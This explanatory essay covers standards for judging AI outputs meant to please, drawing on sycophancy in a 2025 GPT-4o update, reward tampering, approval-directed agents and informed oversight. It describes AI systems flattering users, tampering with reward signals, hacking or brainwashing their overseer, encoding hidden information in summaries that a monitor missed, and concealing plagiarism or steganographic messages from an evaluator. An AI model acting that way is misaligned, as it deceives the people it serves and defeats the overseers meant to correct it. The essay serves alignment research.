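# Informed-endorsement standards for judging AI outputs meant to please or persuade

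## What is an informed-endorsement standard, and which tasks need one?

An informed-endorsement standard is a rule that gives an AI system's output a high score if the person judging it would still approve after learning how the system made it and what the system left out. The rule applies to experiential outputs, such as jokes, songs, consoling messages and persuasive arguments, whose success is partly a matter of how the person judging them experiences them. A high rating for such an output is ambiguous because the output may be good, or it may have influenced the person in a way they would object to if they knew about it. The idea draws on earlier proposals for approval-directed agents, which are AI systems that take whatever action their overseer would rate highest after considering it at length.

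In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. This behaviour is usually called sycophancy.

User ratings had a part in it because of how models are trained. The developer gives a model a prompt, the model writes responses, a reward signal rates each one, and training makes highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. When the ratings come from people, this is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People are too slow to rate everything a model writes during training, so developers commonly collect a sample of human judgements and train a second model, called a reward model, to predict them and score the responses.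 Developers now use much else as well, including synthetic data generated from written principles, but human feedback still plays a central role, as *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, notes.

The April update added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The clicks probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because user feedback sometimes favours agreeable responses, but OpenAI's post doesn't demonstrate this. The update also changed memory and the freshness of the data, each change had looked beneficial by itself, and the post reports no test that isolated the clicks.

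Before launch, OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model in a live comparison seemed to like it, but some of the company's expert testers reported that its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI followed the users' judgement, finished the rollout on Friday 25 April, saw the problem by Sunday and began restoring the old version on Monday. User approval had failed as a training signal, and it failed again as a check on the training because asking people whether they like a model is a poor way to find out whether it is too eager to please them.

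An earlier post, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and described the responses as "overly supportive but disingenuous". Whether a response is disingenuous depends on how it was produced, which a user can't see from a warm reply, so a thumbs-up carries no information about it. By August 2025, according to *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for*, OpenAI was working on measures of long-term usefulness, "not just whether you liked the answer in the moment".

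### Where the value of an output lies

Suppose an AI system designs a footbridge and an engineer rates the design. The design affects the world, since somebody builds the bridge and it holds or sags. It also affects the engineer directly, through the drawings and a confident covering note. The engineer can inspect the finished bridge as well as read the note, and the rating comes out of that whole experience. A diagram of this would have two routes from output to rating:

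- output → world → experience → rating
- output → experience → rating

A bridge is valuable only for what it does in the world. An AI trained to produce bridges might still earn reward by persuading the evaluator that a poor bridge is good. Developers can partly prevent this by basing the reward on load tests and strain gauges and ignoring the AI's covering note.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) gave this kind of picture a formal treatment in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. Their causal influence diagrams use squares for an agent's decisions, diamonds for the rewards it maximises and circles for everything else, with arrows for causal influence. An agent can have a reason to influence some quantity as a means to reward only if that quantity lies on a directed path from one of its decisions to a reward. (The test works in one direction. A missing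 path rules the incentive out, while a path that exists shows only that there may be one.)

They distinguish the reward an agent observes from the reward its designers intended. In one failure they analyse, the agent takes the short route. Its action changes the relation between the true state of affairs and the reward function's input, so the reward rises but the state of affairs does not improve. In one of their hypothetical cases, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver that lets it appear to be at its destination without going there, and it stops driving.

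Their remedies give the reward function something harder to fake than the latest observation. It can receive the full history of the agent's actions and observations. Or, as the researcher Bill Hibbard suggested, it can receive the agent's own estimate of the state of the world, which may be accurate even when the GPS reading is not. Hibbard's remedy works only if the reward function can interpret that estimate correctly, but in principle it lets designers base rewards on the actual state of the world instead of how it appears.

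If the task is a joke instead of a bridge, closing the short route leaves nothing to rate, because a joke can't succeed without reaching someone. Hibbard's remedy doesn't help much either. The desired state of the world is an amused listener, and the system can accurately estimate that the listener is amused whether the laugh came from a good line or from a false story about a colleague.

Everitt and colleagues count an influence on the input as tampering only when it goes beyond an intended range of variation. That range is fairly easy to state for a camera, but stating it is the main difficulty for a consoling message, because the task is to change how the reader feels. They mention a conjecture that social media algorithms alter users' emotional state to collect more likes, and class this as tampering on the assumption that the intended task was to serve useful content. If the intended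 task had been to cheer people up, the same influence would have to be criticized on different grounds.

One of their examples, virtual reality devices, suggests what that criticism might be. People invent these devices partly to fool their own sense of where they are. Someone who puts on a headset usually knows how the pictures are produced and wants them anyway, but would be the victim of a fraud if they mistook the same pictures for the real world. The pictures cause pleasure in the same way in both cases. The difference is what the person knows, and whether they would accept the arrangement if they knew everything about it.

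Most requests fall somewhere between the bridge and the joke. OpenAI's August post mentions two, explaining someone's lab results and giving a pep talk before a tough conversation with a boss. A doctor can check the explanation against the numbers, but it should also leave the patient neither panicked nor falsely calm, and that depends on how the patient reacts. The pep talk's quality depends almost entirely on the listener's experience. A better-informed evaluator helps with the bridge too, but only as a way to learn about the bridge, and a good enough load test could replace the evaluator. With the pep talk, there may be no such separate fact to learn. If so, the listener's informed verdict is part of what makes the talk good, and tasks like that need an informed-endorsement standard.

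### The immediate and the informed rating

Call the person or model whose rating scores the output the evaluator, and write *r* for the rating. The immediate rating is

*r*(output),

the rating that the evaluator gives on seeing only the output. The informed rating is

*r*(output, production facts, omissions),

the rating that the same evaluator would give after also learning how the system produced the output and what it left out. Production facts include the system's sources, its methods and the aim that the output served in training. Omissions are relevant facts or alternatives that the system had available and did not show. Because the evaluator and the output stay the same, any difference between the two numbers comes from the information. The standard scores the output by the informed rating.

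Evaluators should be asked "Do you approve of having been given this?" rather than "Did you enjoy it?", because the standard concerns the whole transaction and not only the experience. The answers can differ. A novelist may hate reading blunt criticism of a manuscript and still be glad to have it. Someone may enjoy a compliment, then learn that the system gives it to every user and wish they had never received it. Asking about approval also allows jokes to be judged fairly, since a joke usually stops being funny once it is explained. An evaluator who has just read how the punchline works won't laugh again, but can still say that the first laugh was fair.

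Developers already use similar language. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, treats reliance on the model as acceptable when it is the kind a person "would endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for code may be happy to rely on the model because they don't want to learn to write it themselves. But people reflect using what they already believe, so if a system has misled them, careful thought may only make them surer.

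Sharma and colleagues studied more than 500,000 interactions that Claude users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Automated classifiers flagged conversations with a moderate or severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, and users gave these a thumbs-up more often than the baseline. Conversations with signs that the user had acted on the model's words, for example by sending an AI-drafted message to a partner, scored well below baseline. Part of that drop results from how these conversations were identified, since the signs often include expressions of regret. Conversations in which users had adopted false beliefs still scored above baseline.

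In its summary of the study, Anthropic describes the gap between how users see such conversations in the moment and how they experience them afterwards as a core part of the challenge. The false-belief cases suggest that asking users later is not enough. Some of these users had ended relationships or lost money, but most still held the false beliefs, so a later rating from them would be no better informed than an early one. The data are limited because the people who click are self-selected and nobody rated what the model might have said instead.

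A reward model doesn't have to inherit the users' bias either. Sharma and colleagues also sampled 32 responses to each of 360 synthetic prompts designed to draw out responses that take over the user's judgement. They then picked the best responses using a reward model that Anthropic had trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Picking by its scores did not much change the share of responses that took over the user's judgement. That is better than the users' raw clicks would suggest, but it means the reward model did not protect against such responses.

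### Three fundraising letters

Suppose a charity asks an AI system for a fundraising letter, and a prospective donor rates each of three drafts out of ten. The charity spends 40 cents of every dollar on administration and further fundraising, and the system had the charity's accounts when it wrote the drafts. The honest letter tells the story of a real family the charity helped and gives the 40-cent figure. The second also gives the figure, but it names and quotes a grateful girl who is invented. The third uses the real family but leaves out overheads. The ratings are made up.

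| Letter | Immediate rating | Rating after production facts only | Informed rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Invented beneficiary | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Silent on overheads | 8 | 8 | 4 |

A different letter scores highest in each column. Training on the immediate ratings makes the system more likely to invent children. A donor who learns how the system wrote each letter discovers the invention, and then rates the letter that omits overheads highest because every sentence in it is true and its sources are sound, so it would also pass a fact-check. The honest letter scores highest only when the donor also learns what the system left out from the accounts, and its score is still 6, as it was at the start.

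The size of the drop from immediate to informed rating shows how much an output's appeal depended on the donor's ignorance. It would be a bad score by itself because it would reward dull letters, which might rate 2 both before and after disclosure. An honest letter can still be moving. If the family's story makes the donor cry, and the donor is still glad to have read it after learning everything, the letter's rating doesn't drop.

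The 4 in the last row depends on the donor. Some people think overheads are a poor guide to whether a charity does good, and one of them might lower the silent letter's score only from 8 to 7. For that donor, the silent letter scores higher than the honest one. This could mean that the standard is working properly, since it reflects what this donor cares about, or that one donor's approval can't be the only thing that counts.

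### An imitation nightingale

Kant described a similar case in 1790, in section 42 of the *Critique of Judgement*. A jovial country host has no nightingale for his guests to hear, so he hides a youth in a thicket to imitate one with a reed or rush in his mouth. The guests are hugely satisfied. But once people realise that the song is a fraud, Kant writes, "no one will long endure listening to this song". He also describes a lover of nature who discovers that the flowers he admires are artificial and the birds are carvings. In the terms above, the song is the output, the boy's imitation is a production fact, and the rating collapses when the evaluator learns of it.

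Kant is explaining only the immediate interest that people take in natural beauty, not a general dislike of fakes. He holds that this interest rests entirely on the thought that nature made the thing. He is less consistent about whether the beauty itself survives when people learn that the thing is artificial. In discussing artificial flowers, he allows that a bare judgement of taste may remain after the interest has gone, but he later writes that even taste can no longer find anything beautiful in imitated birdsong. His only evidence is the anecdote. Later experimenters tested the claim by changing only what people believed about a work's origin.

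His question also differs from the standard's. The guests stop enjoying the song, but they don't necessarily disapprove of the evening. A guest who loves pranks might not want to hear the boy again but still be glad the host went to the trouble, while one who came to the country for the nightingales might feel cheated.

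## Can a system act on the approval its overseer would give after reflection?

An AI system must choose an output before anyone has thought hard about it, so it cannot wait for an informed rating. In December 2014, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed that an agent could act on a prediction of that rating. His essay, which circulates as Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, imagines a human overseer, Hugh, and an agent, Arthur. Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give each available action "if he considered it at length", then takes the action with the highest expected rating.

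A goal-directed agent, by contrast, has some measure of how good a state of the world is. It predicts where each action would lead and picks the one with the best expected result, whether or not any person could follow the reasoning. Arthur needs no such measure, and consequences affect its choice only as far as Hugh would take them into account.

This limits what Arthur can do. In chess, Arthur plays the moves that Hugh would think are good, while a goal-directed program plays moves that are good. Christiano puts the limit at the lesser of Arthur's ability and Hugh's, because Arthur acts only on what looks good to both. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a training method with a similar aim and gives an example from Go. Move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol looked like a blunder to top players, who understood only afterwards that it was brilliant. An agent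 that relied on human foresight would learn such a move with difficulty, if at all.

Hugh might still want Arthur because the rating is hypothetical, so Hugh can be on the beach while many Arthurs predict what he would say. The imagined Hugh can also spend far more time on each decision than the real Hugh has, use computers and assistants, and judge tiny choices, such as which branch of a chess game to explore next. So the limit is Hugh's ability when he has time and help.

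The limit probably matters less for experiential outputs. A chess move can be excellent even if Hugh never understands why, but a consoling message that he would reject after full consideration has failed at much of its purpose.

### When Hugh rates badly

Christiano's main argument for the design is that it fails gracefully. If Hugh, the overseer, is apathetic and rates actions superficially, Arthur, the agent, acts half-heartedly, and Hugh soon notices. By contrast, an agent with a slightly wrong goal would work against its users and have a reason to hide the mistake. Approval direction also avoids locking in early decisions, because the designers don't have to settle on a final goal or a theory of rational choice. Arthur can correct its own design, or even accept a better overseer, if Hugh would approve.

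In an Arbital comment on a later post, Christiano records an objection from Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI safety researcher. Yudkowsky's concern is that a model of human approval might predict that people approve of whatever maximises some notion of utility, and an agent acting on this prediction might kill its users.

The claim that such a system would fail gracefully is also less convincing for outputs meant to please. Christiano expected Hugh, the overseer, to notice the problem unless he had approved of actions that concealed it. Flattery does conceal it, because a superficial judge experiences flattery as good service. The clicks behind GPT-4o's update were hasty approval of this sort, and the updated model was sycophantic, not merely lazy.

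### Learning approval from examples

Christiano offered several ways to define Hugh's approval. If a system could answer questions in ordinary language, the designers could simply ask what rating Hugh would give after a few hours, supposing that he understood the situation. He was less comfortable with a version in which Arthur learns only from examples:

1. Arthur keeps a probabilistic model of its future observations and of the rating that each action would get at each time.
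2. At time *T*, it takes the action with the highest expected rating for time *T*.
3. The clock advances and Arthur records a new observation.
4. Hugh may enter a rating for any time and any action, including an action that Arthur did not take.
5. Arthur updates its model and repeats the process.

A clever AI system, Arthur, would eventually learn that "approval" means whatever its overseer, Hugh, later types in. AIXI, a theoretical agent that plans to collect as much reward as possible, would then try to control what Hugh types. Christiano claimed that Arthur would not. Commenters doubted this because Arthur resembles an AIXI that looks only one step ahead, and such an agent would still seize control of the ratings if it could do so in one step.

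Christiano replied that an action can affect the rating in two ways. It determines which action Hugh is rating, and it may change Hugh himself. AIXI counts both effects, but Arthur counts only the first. Suppose flattery makes Hugh add 0.2 to every rating, but in any given mood he rates honesty 0.1 above flattery. An agent that maximises the number it receives will flatter him, for a net gain of 0.1. Arthur will be honest, because honesty has the higher expected rating whatever Hugh's mood.

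The argument fails if the influence reverses Hugh's ranking. Christiano considered a choice between doing nothing and hacking Hugh, where a hacked Hugh would approve of the hack. With invented ratings, the choice might look like this:

| Action | Rating from Hugh as he is | Rating from hacked Hugh |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Hack Hugh | 0.1 | 1.0 |

AIXI compares the 0.9 rating it would get for doing nothing with the 1.0 it would get for hacking its overseer, Hugh, and hacks him. Arthur, an approval-directed agent, first estimates the probability *p* that Hugh will be in the hacked state when he gives his rating. Doing nothing then has an expected rating of 0.9 − 0.8*p*, and hacking has 0.1 + 0.9*p*, so Arthur hacks if *p* is above about 0.47. But *p* depends on what Arthur does, so Arthur will take whichever action it expects to take. Christiano accepted that lower-level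 parts of the agent would have to decide between the two. For protection, he relied more on keeping actions too small to contain a whole attack and on defining approval as the rating Hugh would give if the action did not happen.

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, turned this separation into a training algorithm. At each step, their agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one and sends the other, called the query, to the supervisor for a rating. Training uses only that rating.

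Write δ(*s*, *a*) for the supervisor's true approval of action *a* in situation *s*, and *c* for whatever tampering adds to the rating. Ordinary training on approval favours the action that maximises

δ(*s*, *a*) + E[*c* | *s*, *a*],

so an action can win by producing a large *c*. When the agent draws the query separately, the expected *c* is the same for every query and cancels out of the average update. Training then favours the action with the highest δ.

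One test of decoupled approval used a simulated 3D world in which an agent collects apples and its feedback is stored as the distance between two movable blocks. An agent trained by standard reinforcement learning moved the blocks enough to count as tampering in 78% of episodes. Agents trained with a policy-gradient method tampered in 18% of episodes when they learned from approval of the action they had just taken, and in 6% when they learned from approval of a separate query (decoupled approval). An agent trained on the true rewards, with no corruptible feedback to exploit, also disturbed the blocks in 6% of episodes. Most of the improvement came with the move to approval, and decoupling removed most of the remaining tampering. The approval came from a network that had already learned the task from true rewards, so the experiment did not require anyone to make difficult judgments.

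The proof assumes that tampering shifts the ratings of all queries by the same amount. Pushing a block can do that, but persuasion usually doesn't, because a slanted argument or a flattering poem raises its own rating rather than every query's. The supervisor has to read the query to rate it, so drawing it separately doesn't stop it from influencing the supervisor.

### Actions that win approval by their description

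Commenters on Christiano's essay used a thought experiment to raise a similar problem. Suppose an enormous computer holds an exact scan of Hugh. For every action Arthur could take, a simulated copy of Hugh reads a detailed description and turns a dial to show how much he approves. If the computer searches enough descriptions, it will find one that brainwashes the copy into turning the dial all the way up.

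Christiano answered that the search would find a brainwashing sequence only if Hugh approved whole sequences at once. If Hugh judges individual actions, the search can find only individual actions that win him over. Christiano also pointed out that such a sequence would do its damage when someone described it to Hugh, not when Arthur carried it out. Ideally Hugh should be smarter than the process that proposes the actions, and Christiano's later work on strengthening overseers with AI assistants aimed to achieve this. He conceded that even then, a long enough search will turn up actions that Hugh misjudges.

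He had been blunter in Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, written about a year after the first essay. If designers train the agent on real ratings, training will optimise its actions "so that merely viewing them will distort the human's judgment". He noted that some safety researchers considered this a deal-breaker.

The problem is worse for experiential outputs, because describing the action is mostly the same as carrying it out. Hugh can read a plan for a bank robbery without anyone losing money, but he can't rate a joke fairly without reading it. Anything in the joke that misleads the simulated Hugh can also mislead the real one. Restricting the system to small actions offers limited protection, since even a very short sentence can be manipulative.

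Farquhar and colleagues' results fit this. Their method rewards each action for its immediate result plus an overseer's estimate of how much it improves future prospects, and the agent never learns to sacrifice reward now for reward later. In one experiment, a language model summarized loan applications to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected them using only the summaries. The researchers rigged the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries, where a monitor missed it. It praised a Welsh applicant's "very low debt-to-income ratio" but warned that an otherwise identical English applicant had very little disposable income. The model did not learn this trick under the new method, but it learned it again when the researchers based approval of the summary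 on the decision a frozen model went on to make.

The method works against schemes that need several steps. The researchers note that the agent still has an incentive to manipulate the approval of its current action, for example by making a human rater think the action will turn out well. They say their method can't solve sycophancy, which needs only one reply.

Demski (2018), in *Stable Pointers to Value II*, is more hopeful about the human's role in approval direction. An agent that plans to maximise someone's eventual approval has a reason to manipulate that person, which Demski calls the hard problem of wireheading. Approval direction avoids this by having the human judge each action instead. Byrnes (2026) explains in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* that the present human evaluates the plan, and someone who has not yet been brainwashed will give a low score to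 "brainwash the human".

Byrnes compares this to pride. Alex admires Hugh, who values honesty, and would love his approval. But Alex won't trick Hugh into thinking him honest, because the Hugh in his imagination is appalled by the plan as soon as Alex thinks of it. The imagined Hugh sees the plan, while the real Hugh, like an ordinary evaluator, would see only Alex's charming behaviour. Byrnes offers the analogy as evidence that minds can work this way, not as a design. He leaves open how an AI would get a reliable substitute for Hugh, or how that substitute could judge ideas that Hugh doesn't understand.

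### Approving of how the agent thinks

Christiano's 2014 essay had already suggested letting Hugh's approval govern Arthur's planning as well. Even if Arthur's outward choices follow Hugh's ratings, it might pursue goals internally, for instance by running a calculation because it will help predict those ratings. An internally approval-directed Arthur would run the calculation because Hugh would rate the decision to run it highly. An agent that only maximises Hugh's ratings may find and take actions that he overrates because he misunderstands them. An internally approval-directed agent wouldn't look for such actions, since Hugh wouldn't approve of the search.

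If Arthur is writing a joke, Hugh might approve of trying out twenty punchlines but not of combing through Hugh's messages for insecurities to exploit. The informed rating takes these production facts into account after Arthur has written the joke, while internal approval direction would apply Hugh's judgement to them during the writing.

Approval-direction can't apply at every level, because working out whether Hugh would approve takes computation too. At some level Arthur just follows instructions and rules of thumb, as a goal-directed program also does. One commenter objected that errors in Hugh's ratings would move down a level. Christiano replied to a similar objection that trouble arises only if something goal-directed lies beneath the lowest approval-directed level.

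Whether designers can avoid that depends on how they build the agent. Christiano first argued that a black-box search, which tries many possible agents and keeps those that perform well, probably couldn't produce approval-directed ones, because it gives designers little control over an agent's internal workings and an agent that wins approval in tests might not seek it elsewhere. He later withdrew this conclusion in a note on the essay, having come to think that powerful search or gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks, probably could produce such agents, and that learning from examples was the version closest to it. He made it a priority either to handle that case or to find out exactly what prevented it.

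### How long should Hugh think, and with what knowledge?

The proposal relies on Hugh's judgment after he has considered the action at length, but long consideration might change him. Christiano worried that someone who thought for a very long time, or found himself inside a thought experiment, might care less about the real world or become convinced that he was living in a simulation. He suggested asking for less reflection instead. A few hours "at my desk under completely normal conditions" would leave a person's values and beliefs much the same and would be easier for Arthur to predict. Designers could gradually move to stranger and more powerful overseers.

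A short period of reflection seems right for experiential outputs. A person who thinks about a condolence note for ten years may end up with views on grief that the person who received it never held. A few hours should be enough to see through many simple tricks.

By the time he wrote *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano preferred to train agents on ratings that people actually give, so people had to be able to carry out the reflection. He suggested that they spend about a week interacting with existing AI systems, but left open whether this would inform them well enough.

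His test for "well enough" was that the evaluator should know everything the AI knows "and nothing more". Suppose an AI must choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Hugh, the evaluator, doesn't have to know where the diamond is. If he has all the evidence the AI has and thinks for at least as long, an AI that predicts his verdict will choose as well as one that predicts the diamond's location.

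Hugh's extra knowledge can even do harm if he uses it carelessly. In another of Christiano's examples, Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes that Hugh knows for certain whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to every other, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur drives. Hugh should instead approve of crossing only if Arthur knew that the bridge was safe, or make the penalty for a collapse far larger than the penalty for caution. He should probably do both. A similar rule seems fair for a joke that hurts someone because of a bereavement the system could not have known about.

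More often Hugh will know too little, which is the problem Christiano's work on informed oversight addresses. Extra time doesn't fix it. A donor could study the fundraising letter with the invented girl all afternoon and still be fooled if the information that she was invented is available only to the system.

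## How can an evaluator learn what the system knew when it made the output?

In March 2016 Christiano stated the donor's difficulty in general form and called it the informed oversight problem. A system, *A*, responds to a prompt, an evaluator scores the output, and training adjusts *A* to earn high scores. The evaluator can only estimate the output's true value. Christiano's goal, as Saunders quotes it in *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, is to change the scoring so that *A* maximises that true value "to the best of *A*'s ability". A weak poet who tries hard meets this goal, but a strong poet who copies a better poem doesn't, even if readers prefer the copy.

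### Why a cleverer evaluator is not enough

The problem seems like it should disappear once *B* knows more than *A*. Suppose *B* has all of *A*'s information about each output and scores the output at its best estimate of *U*. Then, as in Christiano's diamond example, the output *A* thinks is most valuable is also the one it expects to score highest, so honest effort gives *A* its best chance of a high score.

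The condition about information is needed even if *B* is smarter than *A* or better informed in general. Taylor (2016), a survey of open problems in AI alignment, uses plagiarism to explain why. Developers train a system to write original novels, using a large collection of human novels as training data. The system may be much less intelligent than the person judging its work, but it can copy one of those novels and pass it through a simple rewriting scheme so that a text search finds nothing. The judge would see the copying by comparing the two books, but doesn't know which novel was copied.

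The judge lacks a single fact, the title of the book the system copied. The system knows it because it used the book. A more intelligent judge would still lack it. A critic who remembers all 5,000 novels she has read can't recognize a copy of one she hasn't read. Reading the output more carefully doesn't help either, because the copied novel really is as moving as it seems, and the objection is to how it was produced.

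The critic could search the library given enough time, but Taylor gives another example in which more effort doesn't help the evaluator. One system draws pictures of cats, and a second has to make sure that the pictures carry no secret messages to a third party in their lowest-order bits, which change the colours too little to see. In a picture with no message, those bits are random. If the first system encrypts a message with the third party's public key, the bits look just as random to the second system, however intelligent it is, unless it has the private key. To catch the message, the second system would have to know how the first made the picture.

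### Rewarding the system for explaining itself

Christiano suggested that *A* might supply the missing fact. Along with the output *y*, it would produce an explanation *z*, which for a novel could be a list of the works it borrowed from. *B* would read both, and training would reward the sum

*B*(*x*, *y*, *z*) + λ · Info(*z*),

where Info measures how much the explanation tells *B* about the output, and λ is a positive number that sets how much this counts. As Taylor puts the aim, the report should be as informative as possible even when that costs the output its high score, as an admission of plagiarism would.

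Adding the two rewards together doesn't achieve this. Saunders, in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, describes what goes wrong when a good explanation lowers *B*'s opinion of the output. The system will tend either to do things that it can explain well but that aren't good, or to do things that look good and keep the explanation to itself. Some invented scores for a novel show both:

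| What *A* does | *B* | Info | Total at λ = 0.3 | Total at λ = 0.7 | Total at λ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes original work | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Copies and hides the source | 0.9 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Copies and lists the source | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 1.70 |

The hidden copy gets 0.9 from *B* because a better novelist wrote it. Original work earns little for its explanation because there is little to report. Hidden copying has the highest total when λ is below 0.7, and disclosed copying has the highest total above that. Original work is never the best choice, since even at λ = 0.7, where it comes closest, it is 0.06 behind. A developer who raises λ past 0.7 to stop hidden copying therefore gets a system that still plagiarises, because it earns reward for disclosing what it copied.

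Other scores would give a better result. If *B* rated original work at 0.8 instead of 0.7, the original work would win for any λ between 0.5 and 0.75. But to find that range, a developer would have to know roughly what the three scores were, and so would already have to be able to tell copies from originals. The range would probably also vary by prompt.

One problem is that Info, as scored here, increases with the amount confessed. "I copied from nobody" is short, but when it is true it deserves full marks for candour. A plagiarist can write the same sentence, though, and *B* can't credit only the honest writer because it doesn't know who copied.

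It is also hard to say what an explanation should contain. Taylor notes that a list of sources would expose plagiarism, but a system might also hide messages in its output or commit an offence nobody had considered, and it isn't clear what sort of report would be open-ended enough to reveal them all.

A variant gives the output and the explanation separate objectives. The part of *A* that writes the explanation *z* is rewarded only for informing *B*, and the part that writes the output *y* is rewarded only with the score *B* gives after reading *z*. The explaining part lists the sources of any copied work, since *B*'s disapproval doesn't lower its reward. With the figures above, the writing part then receives 0.2 for copying and 0.7 for original work, so it writes original work. This variant also removes the need to choose λ.

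This seems a real improvement, but it requires the explaining part to be as good at describing tricks as the writing part is at performing them. Training still rewards any output whose faults go unexplained. If the writing part finds a disguise that the explaining part can't describe, the score goes back up to 0.9. Taylor treats how to train for both aims together as an open research problem. Christiano was also cautious about explanations in general, and later maintained that rewarding a system for convincing its overseer doesn't obviously encourage the right behaviour, even if the system can explain itself.

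Saunders proposed letting *B* learn from each explanation. *B* would score an output before reading its explanation but after learning from all the earlier ones, and Info would reward only new information. The first time *A* copies a novel and admits it, *A* gets the full 0.9 for the novel and the full reward for the explanation. *B* then knows the trick, so a second attempt gets little reward for either, and *A* does better by writing something original. *A* has no reason to hide the copying to protect its later scores, because training treats each output as a separate episode. Software companies use a similar arrangement when they pay bounties for reports of security holes, since they pay for each hole once and then fix it.

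For this to work, the explanations have to generalise. Naming the copied book helps *B* only with that book, but describing the rewriting scheme helps with every book in the library. Saunders concedes that learning to explain becomes harder when each kind of explanation is rewarded only once. *A* may also be able to carry out a trick before it can explain it well, and until it can, nobody can detect the problem. Tricks that *A* can't explain in general terms are never detected. Such tricks may be common among outputs meant to please, since a compliment aimed at one person's vanity on one evening may teach *B* very little about the next person.

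### Scoring without the missing fact

Other proposals change *A*'s reward instead of giving *B* more information. One of them, *Informed oversight through an entropy-maximization objective*, addresses the problem that many outputs may look equally good to *B*, so *A* can pick a bad one without losing reward. It adds a reward for variety during training. *A* then does best by producing the whole range of good-looking outputs, with higher-scoring ones appearing more often, instead of settling on one.

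That helps if the bad outputs are rare within the range. A reply to the proposal points out that they may be common, because a good plan has to get every step right, while a plan with one subtle bug can vary freely in its other steps. If every original novel has 999 disguised copies that score just as well, a system that samples evenly from the good-looking novels will produce copies 99.9% of the time. The reply also doubts that training could measure the variety properly, since a model that estimates it would be no better than *B* at telling good outputs from bad.

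Saunders's other proposal relies on punishment. *B*'s check only has to catch forbidden outputs occasionally, provided the penalty is large enough to make up for the low odds of detection. Saunders quotes Jeremy Bentham's 1789 rule that a punishment should grow "in proportion as it falls short in point of certainty".

Suppose the library holds 10,000 books and *B* has time to compare the new novel with 100 of them, chosen at random. If *A* copied from one book, *B* catches it 1% of the time. Copying gains *A* 0.2, the difference between 0.9 and 0.7 in the table. If *B* subtracts a penalty *P* whenever it finds a match, *A* loses an average of 0.01*P* by copying, so the penalty must exceed 20 to outweigh the gain. More generally, if cheating gains *g* and *B* catches it with probability *p*, the penalty must exceed *g*/*p*. If *A* combined two books and *B* could recognise the copying only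 with both in hand, *B* would catch it about once in 10,000 times, and the penalty would have to exceed about 2,000.

Saunders explicitly assumes that the pool of possible checks always contains at least one that would expose the concealment, and that *A* correctly understands the altered reward. A careful reasoner could work out that cheating isn't worthwhile even if it had never been caught, but a system that learns by reinforcement changes in response to rewards it has received. If each attempt at copying has a 1% chance of being penalized, the system has about a 63% chance of receiving the penalty at least once in 100 attempts. If the chance is one in a million, it may copy throughout training without ever being penalized.

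Uncertainty also distorts *A*'s choices. Suppose *A* hasn't read the whole library, so its essay might accidentally resemble a book it doesn't know. In Saunders's example, *A* can write about Shakespeare or about an obscure blog post. An accidental match is far more likely with Shakespeare because so many people have written about him, and the essay might match several books at once. *A* therefore chooses the blog post even if the Shakespeare essay would be more valuable. *A* also has a reason to prefer outputs whose faults, if any, would be hard to detect.

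If *B* knew its exact chance *p* of catching a forbidden output, it could remove these distortions by setting the penalty at *c*/*p*, for some fixed cost *c*. An output with probability *f* of being forbidden would then have an expected penalty of

*f* × *p* × *c*/*p* = *f* × *c*,

which depends only on how likely *A* is to be doing something wrong. Saunders calls this knowledge unrealistic and suggests using a low estimate of *p*, which would still deter *A* from known offences and would reduce the distortions without removing them.

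False alarms raise the penalty needed. If *B* wrongly flags honest work with probability ε, the penalty has to satisfy (*p* − ε) × *P* > 0.2. With a 1% chance of detection and one false alarm per 200 honest novels, the minimum penalty doubles from 20 to 40. If *B* accuses honest writers as often as it catches plagiarists, no penalty works. Comparing two texts side by side may produce few false alarms, but judging whether a joke is manipulative could easily produce more false alarms than correct detections.

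Saunders's general definition of a forbidden output comes close to the idea of an informed rating. An output is forbidden if some explanation would make *B* rate it lower than it did at first sight. Both dishonest fundraising letters fail this test, and the honest one passes. But the explanation doesn't have to be true. A false rumour that the charity's director is a thief would lower the honest letter's rating too. In one version of the scheme, *B* can draw its hints at random from all possible strings of text. Most would be gibberish, but Saunders admits that a few might persuade *B* that safe outputs are forbidden.

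### Knowing the system's reasons

Researchers at Google DeepMind have since made informed oversight a principle of their approach to safety. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) states that misalignment would be ruled out if people knew everything the AI system "knew" when it produced an output and always correctly endorsed its outputs.

Shah and colleagues define misalignment as harm that the system causes for intrinsic reasons that its designers would not endorse. An intrinsic reason is a factor that the system could in principle predict, so it must be present in the system or in its training. The system doesn't have to be able to put the factor into words, as long as researchers could train a probe, a small model that reads the network's internal activity, to detect it. They compare this to a person's unconscious biases.

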